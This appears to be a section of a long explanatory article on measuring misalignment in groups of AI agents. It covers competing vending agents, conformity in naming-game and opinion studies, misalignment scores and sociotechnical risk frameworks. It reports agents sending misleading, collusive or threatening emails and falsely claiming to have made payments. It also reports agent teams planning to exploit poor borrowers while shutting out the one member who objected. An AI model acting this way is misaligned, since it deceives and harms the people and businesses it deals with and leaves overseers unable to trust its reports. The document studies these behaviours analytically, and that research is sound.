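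Many of the false claims look more like poor record-keeping. Agents often said they had made a payment when they hadn't. They could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against the bank records, and in 73% of cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. But agents kept their promises to send money or goods more often when they made them in misaligned emails (57%) than in neutral ones (32%).

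Excluding the audited false claims without clear intent lowers the share of misaligned emails from 12.6% to 7.5%. Excluding all false claims lowers it to 4.4%. A buyer who pays for goods that never arrive may not care whether the seller lied or forgot, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

### How did the researchers check the labels?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the emails using a fixed list of definitions, with the model names hidden. It also picked out factual claims, and a program checked them against the simulator's records. This check was needed because the email alone doesn't show that a claim such as "I sent you the money yesterday" is false.

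One author labelled 50 emails by hand, and the AI judge agreed on 46 of them. Most of the emails were plainly harmless, so this agreement overstates how well the judge detects misalignment. The published error rates imply that the author marked seven emails as misaligned, and that the judge caught four of those and wrongly flagged one other. Correcting for such errors raises the estimate to 18.7%, with an interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. The author had also written the definitions, so the test measures how well the judge applied them, not whether other people would accept them.

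Li and colleagues then repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI.

| Who flagged the email | Share of all emails |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.4% |
| All three judges | 7.4% |
| At least one judge | 16.6% |

The similar totals are reassuring, but the judges can make the same mistakes. All three gave identical verdicts on the 50 hand-labelled emails and missed the same three misaligned ones. There is little sign that Claude favoured itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest misalignment rate of the 13 models when running a vending business.

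The evidence for the effect of low stock is weaker than that for the overall rate. The factor fell from 1.58 to 1.36 with Gemini's labels and to 1.31 with GPT's, and neither result was statistically significant.

### Two meanings of "misaligned"

| | Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' goals | One shared task | Rival businesses |
| What the researchers judged | The finished proposal or program | Each email |
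| Standard | Harm criteria from a behaviour specification, misinformation, or missed sepsis cases | A list of misleading, collusive or threatening acts |
| Comparison | A single agent with the same model | None for emails, since an agent alone has no rivals to write to |

The 12.6% can't be compared with a gap of 2.92 points, because Li and colleagues flagged emails for what they said, whether or not they led to harm. If the bank's consultants had planned their scheme in honest, polite emails, none would have been flagged. An agent that lies to a rival about a payment has written a misaligned email even if nobody loses money. The 12.6% also doesn't show that competition made the agents misbehave, because there is no figure for the same models writing similar emails without competing.

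The misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues measures conflict between the goals of pairs of agents, which neither study measures. For example, four vending agents each want the highest profit for their own business. If an analyst sets every conflict value at 0.8 and every weight at 1, the score is 0.8, even though seven out of eight emails in the simulation were not misaligned.

A consultancy can have the opposite result. Suppose five agents work on the bank's proposal and all want to increase the bank's profits, so their misalignment score on that problem area is 0. On a second area, the fair treatment of borrowers, the research director opposes targeting poor households, with a weight of 0.9. The other four have narrow tasks that don't mention fairness, so they have no goal there. An agent without a goal conflicts with nobody, so this score is also 0, even if the agents' work adds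 up to a plan for targeting poor households.

Now suppose the other four actively want to target those households, with a weight of 0.8, and the conflict value is 1. The director conflicts with each of them, so four of the ten pairs are in conflict. Each of these pairs contributes √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85, and the score for fair treatment is 0.34. If the four then stop emailing the director and finish the proposal themselves, the score for the remaining team drops to 0, which counts as perfect alignment even though they have shut out the only member who objected.

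The analyst could add the developer, who wrote the specification, to the population. With a weight of 1 for fair treatment, the developer would conflict with all four remaining agents, and the score would rise to 0.36. But adding the developer raises the score only if some agent holds a goal that conflicts with the specification. According to the news team's documentation, there would be little misinformation, as the specification required, and perhaps no agent wanted anything else. The score would then be 0 even with the developer included, although 88% of the recommendations were misinformation. An analyst could infer a different goal from the ranking code, but only after reading the code or running the program and counting the fake articles.

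## Can a population of AI agents settle on something its members do not favour?

In the consultancies and software teams, agents had different roles and a shared task. Groups with neither can also go wrong, because agents adjust to one another. If each agent follows what the others seem to be doing, they may all end up with a choice that most of them wouldn't have made alone. This is a form of collective misalignment, in which a group's outcome departs from what its members favour or do when they act alone. Two studies published in 2026 looked for it in groups of identical agents, one with a word game and the other with political opinions.

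### Agreeing on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.

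Each agent remembers its last five rounds, including both players' words and the points. Its prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group, so no agent is trying to get the whole group to agree. Even so, almost all the groups settled on a single word.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The researchers tested eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his" or "old" and "young". They chose words that often reveal bias in language models, but in the game they are only labels, so choosing one expresses no opinion about anybody.

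An agent that remembers up to five rounds and chooses between two words can be in only 1,365 states, counting the empty memory at the start. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in each state, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. The 2025 preprint compares some of the simulations with groups in which the models answered every round themselves, and the results are very close.

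An agent's individual bias is how it chooses before it has played any rounds. Flint and colleagues compared this with the word that groups of 24 agents settled on, over 1,000 runs for each model and word pair. They found three kinds of departure:

| What interaction did | Agents with no history | Groups of 24 | Example, in both Llama and GPT groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified a bias | Lean towards one word | Settle on it even more often | "Mexican" over "American" |
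| Created a bias | Neutral | Settle on one word more often than the other | "African" over "White" |
| Reversed a bias | Lean towards one word | Settle more often on the other | "gay" over "straight" |

Suppose two new agents each pick "Mexican" with probability 0.6 and "American" with probability 0.4. They both pick "Mexican" 36% of the time and both pick "American" 16% of the time, so 69% of first-round matches are on "Mexican". A match encourages both agents to pick the same word again, which amplifies their initial preference.

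Simpler versions of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, also produce amplification, but not the other two results. Those two seem to require agents whose preferences change with experience. A model might lean towards "straight" when its memory is empty but towards "gay" when its memory contains a mixture of both words. Only an agent's first choice comes from an empty memory, so its leaning with a mixed memory can decide the outcome. Flint and colleagues also attribute the results to how agents respond to their history. They can't tell how much of each model's bias comes from its original training data, its later training or the wording of the prompt.

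The direction of the bias depended on the model. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" over "his", while Llama and GPT groups favoured "his". However, agents with no history behaved almost identically in all four models.

### Larger groups are more predictable

GPT-4o agents were neutral between "African" and "White" before they played. The larger the group, the more often it settled on "African":

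| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, a few lucky matches affect only a small share of the agents, so the model's general tendency eventually determines which word wins. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

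Group size can also change which word a group settles on. Given "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", and groups shifted towards "gay" only when they had six or more members. A developer who tested one agent, or a group of four, would have predicted the wrong result for a group of 24. Flint and colleagues conclude that safety tests should cover a range of group sizes.

They also worked out what happens in an infinitely large group. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing an agent in state j. The share then changes at the rate

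−xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term covers agents leaving state k, and the second covers agents entering it. When everyone remembers only one word and keeps picking it, the shares stop changing. The researchers then checked whether a small disturbance to this consensus would die out or grow. For most models and word pairs, either only the favoured consensus was stable, or both consensuses were stable but the usual starting point led to the favoured one. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither was stable, which explains why large Llama groups often failed to agree on that pair.

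### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Three of the same researchers had published an earlier study of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections to it in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They argued that the program made agents keep only the last word they had matched on, so it was trivial that they picked it again. They also argued that language models were trained on text about such games and may be reproducing the known result. They described the game to 14 models and asked questions about it. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one choice.

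In a published *Reply*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the models treated the game as one against a single partner. In a group, sticking to the first successful word would hinder general agreement, because different pairs start with different words. They also described Llama groups that settled on one word and later switched to the other without outside influence, which is hard to explain if the agents were reproducing a memorised outcome.

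The first objection is weaker against the 2026 study, whose agents remember their last five rounds in full. The second might explain why groups agree at all, but someone who has read every paper on the naming game wouldn't know whether a group of Phi agents will choose "her" or "his". Training data may well have shaped the leanings that decide this, but for a company that runs many copies of a model, the outcome is the same whatever the source of those leanings.

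### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game earn points for agreeing. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that got no reward for agreement. Each of 50 agents started with one of two opinions, such as "gun control" or "gun rights". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and weren't shown their own previous answers.

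The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as "pizza" and "pasta". As in the naming game, all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved towards self-identification. When 15 agents started with self-identification and 35 with biological sex, some runs moved towards self-identification and others towards biological sex. When only 5 started with self-identification and 45 with biological sex, almost every run ended with the whole group agreeing on biological sex. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment because the group settled on the opposite of what it chose from an even start.

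The starting point didn't always matter. Gemma groups moved towards "renewable energy" even when nearly all the agents began with "fossil fuels", and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always moved towards gender self-identification.

The researchers described the agents' choices with one equation. The balance of opinion, *m*, is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

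P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures bias towards the first opinion. If β is 0, agents choose at random.

For example, let β be 2 and *h* be 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If the group is 45 to 5 in favour of that opinion, the agent picks it 97% of the time, and if the group is 45 to 5 against, only 6% of the time. The bias is the same in all three cases, but in the last one the majority outweighs it. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field.

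### When can a disfavoured consensus last?

In a large group, the average balance among newly chosen opinions is the probability of picking the first opinion minus the probability of picking the second, which works out as tanh β(m + h). The group stays where it is if this equals the current balance:

m = tanh β(m + h)

With β at 2 and *h* at 0.1, this has three solutions. In a group of 50, they correspond to roughly 49, 20 and 2 agents supporting the favoured opinion. The middle solution is a tipping point. A group that starts with more than 20 supporters tends to end up with nearly everyone supporting the favoured opinion, while a group that starts with fewer tends to end up with almost no supporters.

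A larger bias brings the tipping point and the lowest solution closer together. Eventually they meet and disappear, and after that the group always returns to the opinion it favours. At the moment they meet, the curve tanh β(m + h) just touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1, and the curve has a slope of β(1 − m²) at any point where it meets the line. Setting these equal gives

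m = −√(1 − 1/β)

when *h* is positive. This works only if β is greater than 1, so agents must conform strongly enough for a disfavoured consensus to last at all. Substituting this value of *m* into the earlier equation gives the largest bias that conformity can overcome:

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 2, this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A disfavoured consensus can last if the size of the bias, in either direction, is below this limit.

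| Conformity (β) | Limit on the bias | Chance of picking the favoured opinion when the others are evenly split, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The last column, calculated from the equation, shows how strong a preference a group can override. If β is 3, an agent may choose one side more than nine times out of ten when the other agents are evenly split, and a group of such agents can still get stuck on the other side.

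De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and *h* for each model and opinion pair. More than 60% of the pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, which they call ChatGPT. To check the theory, they took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with about 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The limit separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered.

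The equation strictly applies to very large groups. In a group of 50, a run of unlikely choices could eventually move the agents out of a state they are stuck in, so the researchers describe these states as long-lived rather than permanent. They also found that temporary outside pressure can cause a lasting shift in a group's opinion.

The S-shaped pattern held across randomness settings, in groups of 20 to 500, and with five versions of the prompt. But β and *h* changed somewhat with the prompt's wording, so the same opinion pair could be below the limit with one prompt and above it with another, which makes the percentages rough. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones in the same family, but the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families tested. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, but none of their nine models was at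 the frontier in 2026, and the Gemini and GPT models answered with little or no reasoning.

### Misaligned with what?

In both studies, "misaligned" means contrary to the agents' own tendency. Flint and colleagues state that their measure is internal to the game and doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a group pushed to the side its members don't favour would systematically deviate from human values, but their experiment doesn't show this. People disagree about gun control and gender self-identification, so a group that ends up against the model's usual view moves away from some people's values and closer to other people's.

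They also describe their agents as individually aligned, but they estimated the bias from agents who could see everyone else's opinions, which doesn't show what the agents would say without seeing them. Flint and colleagues found that a single agent's preference can differ from the group's tendency, so a group could be misaligned by one of these standards and not the other.

It is also unclear how much the agents resemble people who give in to social pressure. Unlike a person in a meeting, who has a view before the others speak, an agent in this experiment has no record of its last answer, no reasons to consider, and a prompt consisting mostly of one opinion repeated dozens of times. It may just be continuing the pattern. The cause may not matter much for a system in which agents see one another's answers in a list, but the result is weaker evidence about agents that argue with one another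 or remember their principals' instructions.

### Agents that differ and give reasons

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 more varied groups, most with 32 agents. For political statements, each agent had its own personality and political background. For maths problems, each had seen the solution to a different problem. Agents first answered alone, then over eight rounds exchanged short messages giving reasons. The program labelled each connection between agents as friendly or unfriendly.

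The agents first answered alone, so the researchers could see whether a group later moved away from what most of its members favoured. With two of the four models in the main experiment, a clear initial majority became a split or reversed in 11–12% of groups. On maths problems, groups changed from wrong to correct answers more often than the reverse, partly because agents with the correct answer had more influence. On political statements, which have no correct answer, groups tended to drift towards the political right with three of the four models.

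El and colleagues predicted the agents' opinions with an equation similar to the one above, but with a separate bias for each agent and different strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections. The equation also predicted opinions in a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its accuracy for an agent's next opinion was about 80%, on a scale where assuming that no agent ever changes sides scores 50%. Conformity therefore isn't limited to groups of identical agents, although the exact limit derived for those groups doesn't apply to mixed ones.

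Who can talk to whom may also matter. In the two studies of identical agents, any agent could meet or see any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead applies the naming game to networks, using the same four models. All these studies give agents only two options, so a group cannot settle on a compromise.

Agents may also go along with a group in public without changing their minds. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a return to office work. In their prompts, 16 agents were told that they privately opposed the policy and 4 that they supported it. Depending on the model, 64–94% of the opponents didn't speak against it. Most groups changed little when another participant voiced concerns.

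The opponents' prompts also told them to fit in and described the policy as popular. With both removed, the figures were still 52–92%. However, YS counted neutral statements as conforming, so some of these agents may have been vague without endorsing the policy. A prompt had also assigned the agents their opposition, and an agent may give up an assigned opinion more easily than one that comes from its training or its principal.

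### A unanimous group has no conflict

Suppose 50 agents start evenly divided on a question, with every conflict value and importance weight at 1. Of the 1,225 pairs, 625 are in conflict, so the misalignment score defined by Kierans and colleagues is 0.51. Once all the agents agree, the score is 0, whether or not they favoured the opinion they settled on.

If five people hold the opinion that the agents abandoned, an analyst could add them to the population. Each of the five conflicts with all 50 agents, which makes 250 conflicting pairs out of 1,485, and the score rises to only 0.17. The result depends heavily on who is counted:

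| Population | Misalignment score | Each person's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | 0 | None |
| 50 agents and 5 people | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 50 agents, counted as one, and 5 people | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50 agents and 50 people | 0.51 | 0.51 |

In the second row, the agents' agreement with one another hides how isolated the people are, much as copies of the shopping recommender hid the parent's conflict. The last row would apply if each agent acted for a different person and all of those people held the opposite opinion to the agents. Every person would then disagree with their own agent, even though the agents by themselves score 0.

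Hidden opinions cause a similar problem. In YS's discussions, 16 opponents and 4 supporters would have a score of 0.34 based on their private views. If all the opponents publicly endorsed the policy, an analyst with only the transcript would calculate a score of 0.

An analyst has to compare the outcome with an earlier record of the members' views to detect a departure from what they favoured. If 20 of 32 agents favour a proposal when asked alone, and all 32 oppose it after a discussion, the misalignment score falls from 0.48 to 0, even though 20 agents, or 63% of the group, have reversed their original view. That percentage measures the reversal but does not show whether it was a mistake, since the 12 original opponents may have had the better argument.

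## What must a sociotechnical account include besides a score?

A group's misalignment score can fall because its members have settled their differences, because they have stopped emailing the one who objected, or because someone has started more copies of an agent. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a sociotechnical account, which describes the technology as well as who the people and AI agents are, what they can do to one another and how they make decisions.

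### Studying people and tools together

The sociotechnical view began around 1950, when researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines that had introduced new machinery. The results had been disappointing, partly because the machines came with a new division of labour that broke up small teams used to doing the whole job together. The lesson was to design the work and the equipment together.

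Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, applied this kind of thinking to machine learning. Computer scientists often describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, which they call abstraction. Selbst and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or an employer and not of the software it uses. They describe five traps:

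- Framing: leaving out part of the system that affects the result, such as the judge who reads a tool's recommendation.
- Portability: moving a tool to a setting it doesn't suit, for example from hiring to criminal justice.
- Formalism: replacing a disputed idea, such as fairness, with a formula.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how people change their behaviour when the tool arrives.
- Solutionism: assuming that the best answer must involve technology.

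In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. As their title suggests, the dispute is also about who sets the terms. Technical skill helps people estimate how likely a harm is, but it gives them no special authority to decide which harms count or whose values matter. Still, after a workshop described by Stanford Ethics in Society, Lazar said that setting goals such as "safety" requires deep technical work as well as an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

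Government bodies now use similar language. The US standards agency NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature", as quoted in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026). *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) lists bureaucracy, labour practices, social conventions and power among the forces that affect how safe AI is. Few people would disagree, but an analyst still needs to know what to record.

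### Who is affected?

Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing if released before trial. The judge sees the estimate as a recommendation and then decides.

Suppose an analyst counts four agents: the judge, the court's administrator, the company that sells the software, and the software itself. All four have the goal of reducing missed hearings, so the analyst sets each conflict value at 0.1 and each weight at 1, which gives a misalignment score of 0.10. This count leaves out the defendant, who doesn't use the software but has the most to lose. Adding one defendant, whose goal has a conflict value of 0.9 with each of the other four agents' goals, raises the score to 0.42.

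Analysts may miss people like the defendant because other groups are easier to reach. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers" if they listen mainly to groups they already know. They recommend working with advocacy organisations or directly with the people a tool affects.

The analyst also has to limit the population. The defendant's children, the defendant's employer and possible victims of crime all have a stake in the decision, and no formula determines which of them to include. A reader can judge the choice only if the analyst states whom the population leaves out and why.

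### What can they do to one another?

The judge can send the defendant to jail, but the defendant has no comparable power over the judge. The score leaves out this difference, as it does with the forum's AI moderator.

New technology can also shift power without changing anyone's goals. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley's study of two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians used the scanners in an existing power struggle, disagreeing over who could run them and interpret the results. If both groups wanted control throughout, the misalignment score would be the same whichever group won.

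LaCroix argues that, with AI, much of this power comes from control over information. For each pair, an analyst could therefore record what each member can do to the other without consent, and whether the other can find out, refuse or appeal.

Some of these powers come with a role. In the AI consultancy that planned to sell loans to poor households, the score for fair treatment was 0.34 when the research director opposed the plan and the other four agents supported it. If the director's role includes a veto, the plan stops, but if the director can only give advice, the others can go ahead. The score is 0.34 in both cases because the goals and weights are the same.

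Institutions can also change what a system does in practice. A court's software might recommend releasing 70 out of 100 defendants from each of two ethnic groups. If the judge follows every recommendation for the first group but detains ten of the people it recommended releasing from the second, the court releases 70% of one group and 60% of the other, even though the software treats them equally. The misalignment score for that problem area would still be 0 if the judge, the court and the vendor all sincerely wanted equal treatment. Selbst and colleagues similarly argue that a tool's fairness guarantees may not hold if judges follow its recommendations only some of the time.

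Similar problems arise in teams of AI agents. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe alignment in such teams as partly an organisational problem. They sort values into three levels, with higher levels constraining lower ones: universal values, those of a country or industry, and those of a particular organisation. In the consultancy example, the bank's desire for profit would be at the lowest level, below lending law and a general duty not to exploit people. The scheme leaves out the values of individuals, so it can't represent a parent's wish for less junk in the house.

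### How do people and systems change each other?

McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents, partly because values and circumstances change. A misalignment score that is low this year may rise later, and it may have dropped for a bad reason.

Courts, for example, sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and preventing further crimes. A risk score addresses only the last, and Selbst and colleagues warn that judges may start to favour the purpose that has a score. Suppose a judge who cares mainly about rehabilitation sees risk scores every day and gradually shifts focus to the risk of further crimes. The conflict value between the judge and the software might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. An analyst would record an improvement, even though the court had moved away from one of its purposes without anyone deciding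 that it should.

Defendants can adapt too. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, relied partly on a questionnaire that included questions such as how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants who guess what the question is for have a reason to lie, and if they do, the tool becomes less accurate.

Politics can change the purpose of a tool even if the software stays the same. Selbst and colleagues imagine a place that adopts risk scores to keep fewer people in jail, then elects a government that uses them to keep more people there. To follow such changes, an analyst needs both a series of scores and a record of who uses the system, for what purpose and under whose authority.

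### Four things to specify

Dönmez and Falenska propose that a claim about alignment should specify four things. The table applies their list to the shopping app.

| What to specify | Question | Possible answer for the shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment target | How should the system behave? | It should stop recommending items that shoppers will regret buying |
| Normative concept | What makes that behaviour desirable? | Thrift, which many shoppers value |
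| Methodology | How will researchers model and test it? | Train the recommender on returns as well as purchases, then survey shoppers a month later |
| Theoretical framework | What justifies these choices for these people? | Milton Rokeach's work on values, which separates the ends people want from the means they prefer |

They reviewed research on language technology to see how often authors do this. They began with 37,260 abstracts and used keywords and automatic sorting to cut these to 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts, which left 281 papers. The annotators labelled each paper with its alignment target. The most common label was "underspecified", which they used when an abstract did not clearly state a target.

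The largest group, with 75 papers, treated alignment as optimising for people's preferences, usually without examining the values or norms behind them. Another 66 papers dealt with values, morals or culture. Because the annotators assigned targets from abstracts, some papers may have stated their targets later in the text. The review also covers only one research community, and alignment researchers elsewhere may be more or less precise.

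The misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues does fairly well on method, since it has a definite formula, but less well on the normative concept. If a propagandist joins the population, their goals count as much as anyone else's, and the model has no principle for deciding whether they should. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that their own framework doesn't settle such questions either. It can make a choice of values explicit without showing which values should govern a system.

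### Can one number cover the human side?

Some engineers have tried to put these social factors back into a formula. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from a standard definition of risk as a list of possible accidents, each with a likelihood *f* and a harm *c*. They multiply the list by a new factor, socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {⟨s₁, f₁, c₁⟩, ⟨s₂, f₂, c₂⟩, …}

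where each *s* is an accident scenario. STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that the people, technology and organisation work well together and reduce the risk, 1 means that they have no effect on it, and a value above 1 means that they increase it.

The factor has three parts. The technical part covers how clearly the system and its developers explain its task, workings and limits. The human part covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system. The organisational part covers safety culture and training. Flehmig and colleagues suggest estimating these with a mixture of measurements and expert judgment, but they don't say how to combine them.

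How the three parts are combined can change the result. Suppose they score 0.6, 0.6 and 1.5, where lower is better. Averaging them gives 0.9, which would count as good alignment, while taking the worst gives 1.5, which would not. Flehmig and colleagues say the factor can fall below 1 only if all three parts are aligned, so a simple average would break their rule.

Flehmig and colleagues study a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the ordinary risk equation, the additions appear to make the system safer. The researchers argue that the additions could make it more dangerous, for example if nobody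 explains the monitor properly or if operators don't know what to do when it disagrees with the AI.

This warning is sensible, but multiplying by a single factor is a poor way to act on it, partly because it can count the same problem twice. Suppose a port with poorly trained operators has a serious accident once in 50 years, and good training would reduce this to once in 100. An analyst who doubles the port's recorded accident rate to account for poor training gets one accident in 25 years, which is twice the true rate.

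A single factor also changes every scenario by the same proportion. Imagine that two kinds of accident each kill one person per century on average. In one, operators ignore a correct warning. In the other, a hose bursts too suddenly for anyone to react. Better training halves the deaths from ignored warnings but can't prevent the burst hose, so the total falls from 2 to 1.5. A factor of 0.75 gives the right total but puts each kind of accident at 0.75 deaths per century, when the true figures are 0.5 and 1. Someone using these figures to decide what to fix next would underestimate the risk of a burst hose.

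The upper limit of 2 is hard to justify as well. If operators who used to ignore 1% of warnings start ignoring half of them, accidents from ignored warnings could become 50 times as common, but the factor can at most double the estimate.

Multiplication would be reasonable if the original likelihoods assumed a standard workforce and organisation, and if any departure from that standard affected every scenario equally. The hydrogen system doesn't meet the second condition. Flehmig and colleagues trace the effects to particular steps in an accident, such as whether the AI predicts the leak, and an analyst could change the probabilities of those steps directly. The researchers concede that the ordinary equation can already include social factors this way, though they worry that analysts will overlook them. They don't calculate a value of STA for either design, and they say that the case is not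 a formal validation. For now, the three parts are more useful to analysts as a checklist than as a multiplier.

### Can a fair procedure replace agreement on values?

When a town of ten people splits five to three over closing a street, with two undecided, the misalignment score is 0.33. The score is the same whether the mayor closes the street overnight or the residents debate it and vote, provided nobody changes their mind. But the three opponents have more reason to accept the result of a vote.

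Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, distinguish two reasons people may accept a decision they disagree with. They may believe the decision-maker knows better, as passengers do with a pilot, or they may accept the procedure behind the decision, as voters do with an election. If people could agree on fair procedures for aligning AI, they could accept a system's decisions even when they thought them morally wrong.

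Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment. They reject two common targets, human intentions and the rule that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". In their view, these targets give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and leave out the need to justify the system to the people it affects. They would instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes.

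One such process is John Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil, who did not know their own position, were more likely than people who knew theirs to choose principles that prioritise the worst-off, and to endorse that choice on reflection. The difference came from greater attention to fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk.

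This is good evidence that a procedure can affect which principles people choose. It also shows why agreeing on a procedure may be difficult. Someone who expects to lose under a principle that favours the worst-off can predict the veil's effect and object to its use, which turns a disagreement about values into one about procedures.

Current training methods are much less democratic than an election. Schuster and Kilov examine three: collecting moral judgments from crowds, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. They argue that none gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the result. Contributing a few judgments to a dataset does not give someone a say in how the system will be used.

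Supporters of crowdsourcing sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns the chance that a majority is right. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right 65% of the time, and larger crowds do better. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority is right just 35% of the time, and larger crowds do worse. Doctors can check a diagnosis of skin cancer with a biopsy, but there is no comparable test of whether people judging a disputed moral question are right more than half the time.

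LaCroix raises a different objection, which applies even to an ideal procedure. Suppose a city's residents vote fairly to reduce burglaries by adopting software that directs police patrols. If the developer trains it on arrest records, which are a poor guide to crime, the software will still optimize for the wrong objective, and residents who can't inspect it may never find out.

Defenders of fair procedures can reply that the procedure shouldn't end with the vote. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes channels for dissent before, during and after a decision about values. If residents could see where the patrols went and reopen the decision, they might correct the objective. This answers only part of the objection, because residents need that information and someone needs the skill to rewrite the objective. A fair procedure can settle whose values should prevail, but people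 still have to turn the decision into a working system and check what it does.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. If bank customers agree that an AI system should protect privacy and prevent fraud, the system still has to decide whether to report an unusual transfer. Razeghi cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference training data. How a model resolves such cases may be visible only in the responses it gives in use, so an audit based on other text can miss it. People who want a say in how the bank's system works would therefore need to review some of its decisions as well as its principles.

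### Is the sociotechnical view too broad?

An account that includes everyone affected, their powers, their institutions and their history could grow without limit. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and that including everyone and everything connected to a tool would remove the benefits of abstraction. As a compromise, they propose including at least one technical element and one social one, such as a court's software and the judge who reads its recommendations. Researchers could then run a pilot to see how often judges follow the recommendations, and for which defendants.

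With this compromise, engineers lose much of the advantage of reusable software, because a model of one court's judges may not work for another court. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and also recommend asking whether to build the tool at all. That advice is more useful to someone who can still decline to build it than to an engineer whose court the law requires to use a risk score.

A broad definition can also make a word less useful. LaCroix's discussion of alignment covers underpaid data workers, the use of copyrighted material and the carbon emissions from training. These are serious matters, but if any of them is enough to make a system misaligned, the word no longer distinguishes an app that sells people junk from one that doesn't. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* reports a similar complaint from Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, who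 objected to using that term for both threats to human civilisation and the lack of diversity in AI-generated pictures.

A more serious danger is that no evidence could count against a sociotechnical claim. For example, any accident record would be consistent with Flehmig and colleagues' claim that social factors may reduce or amplify the hydrogen system's risk, "depending on deeper assessment".

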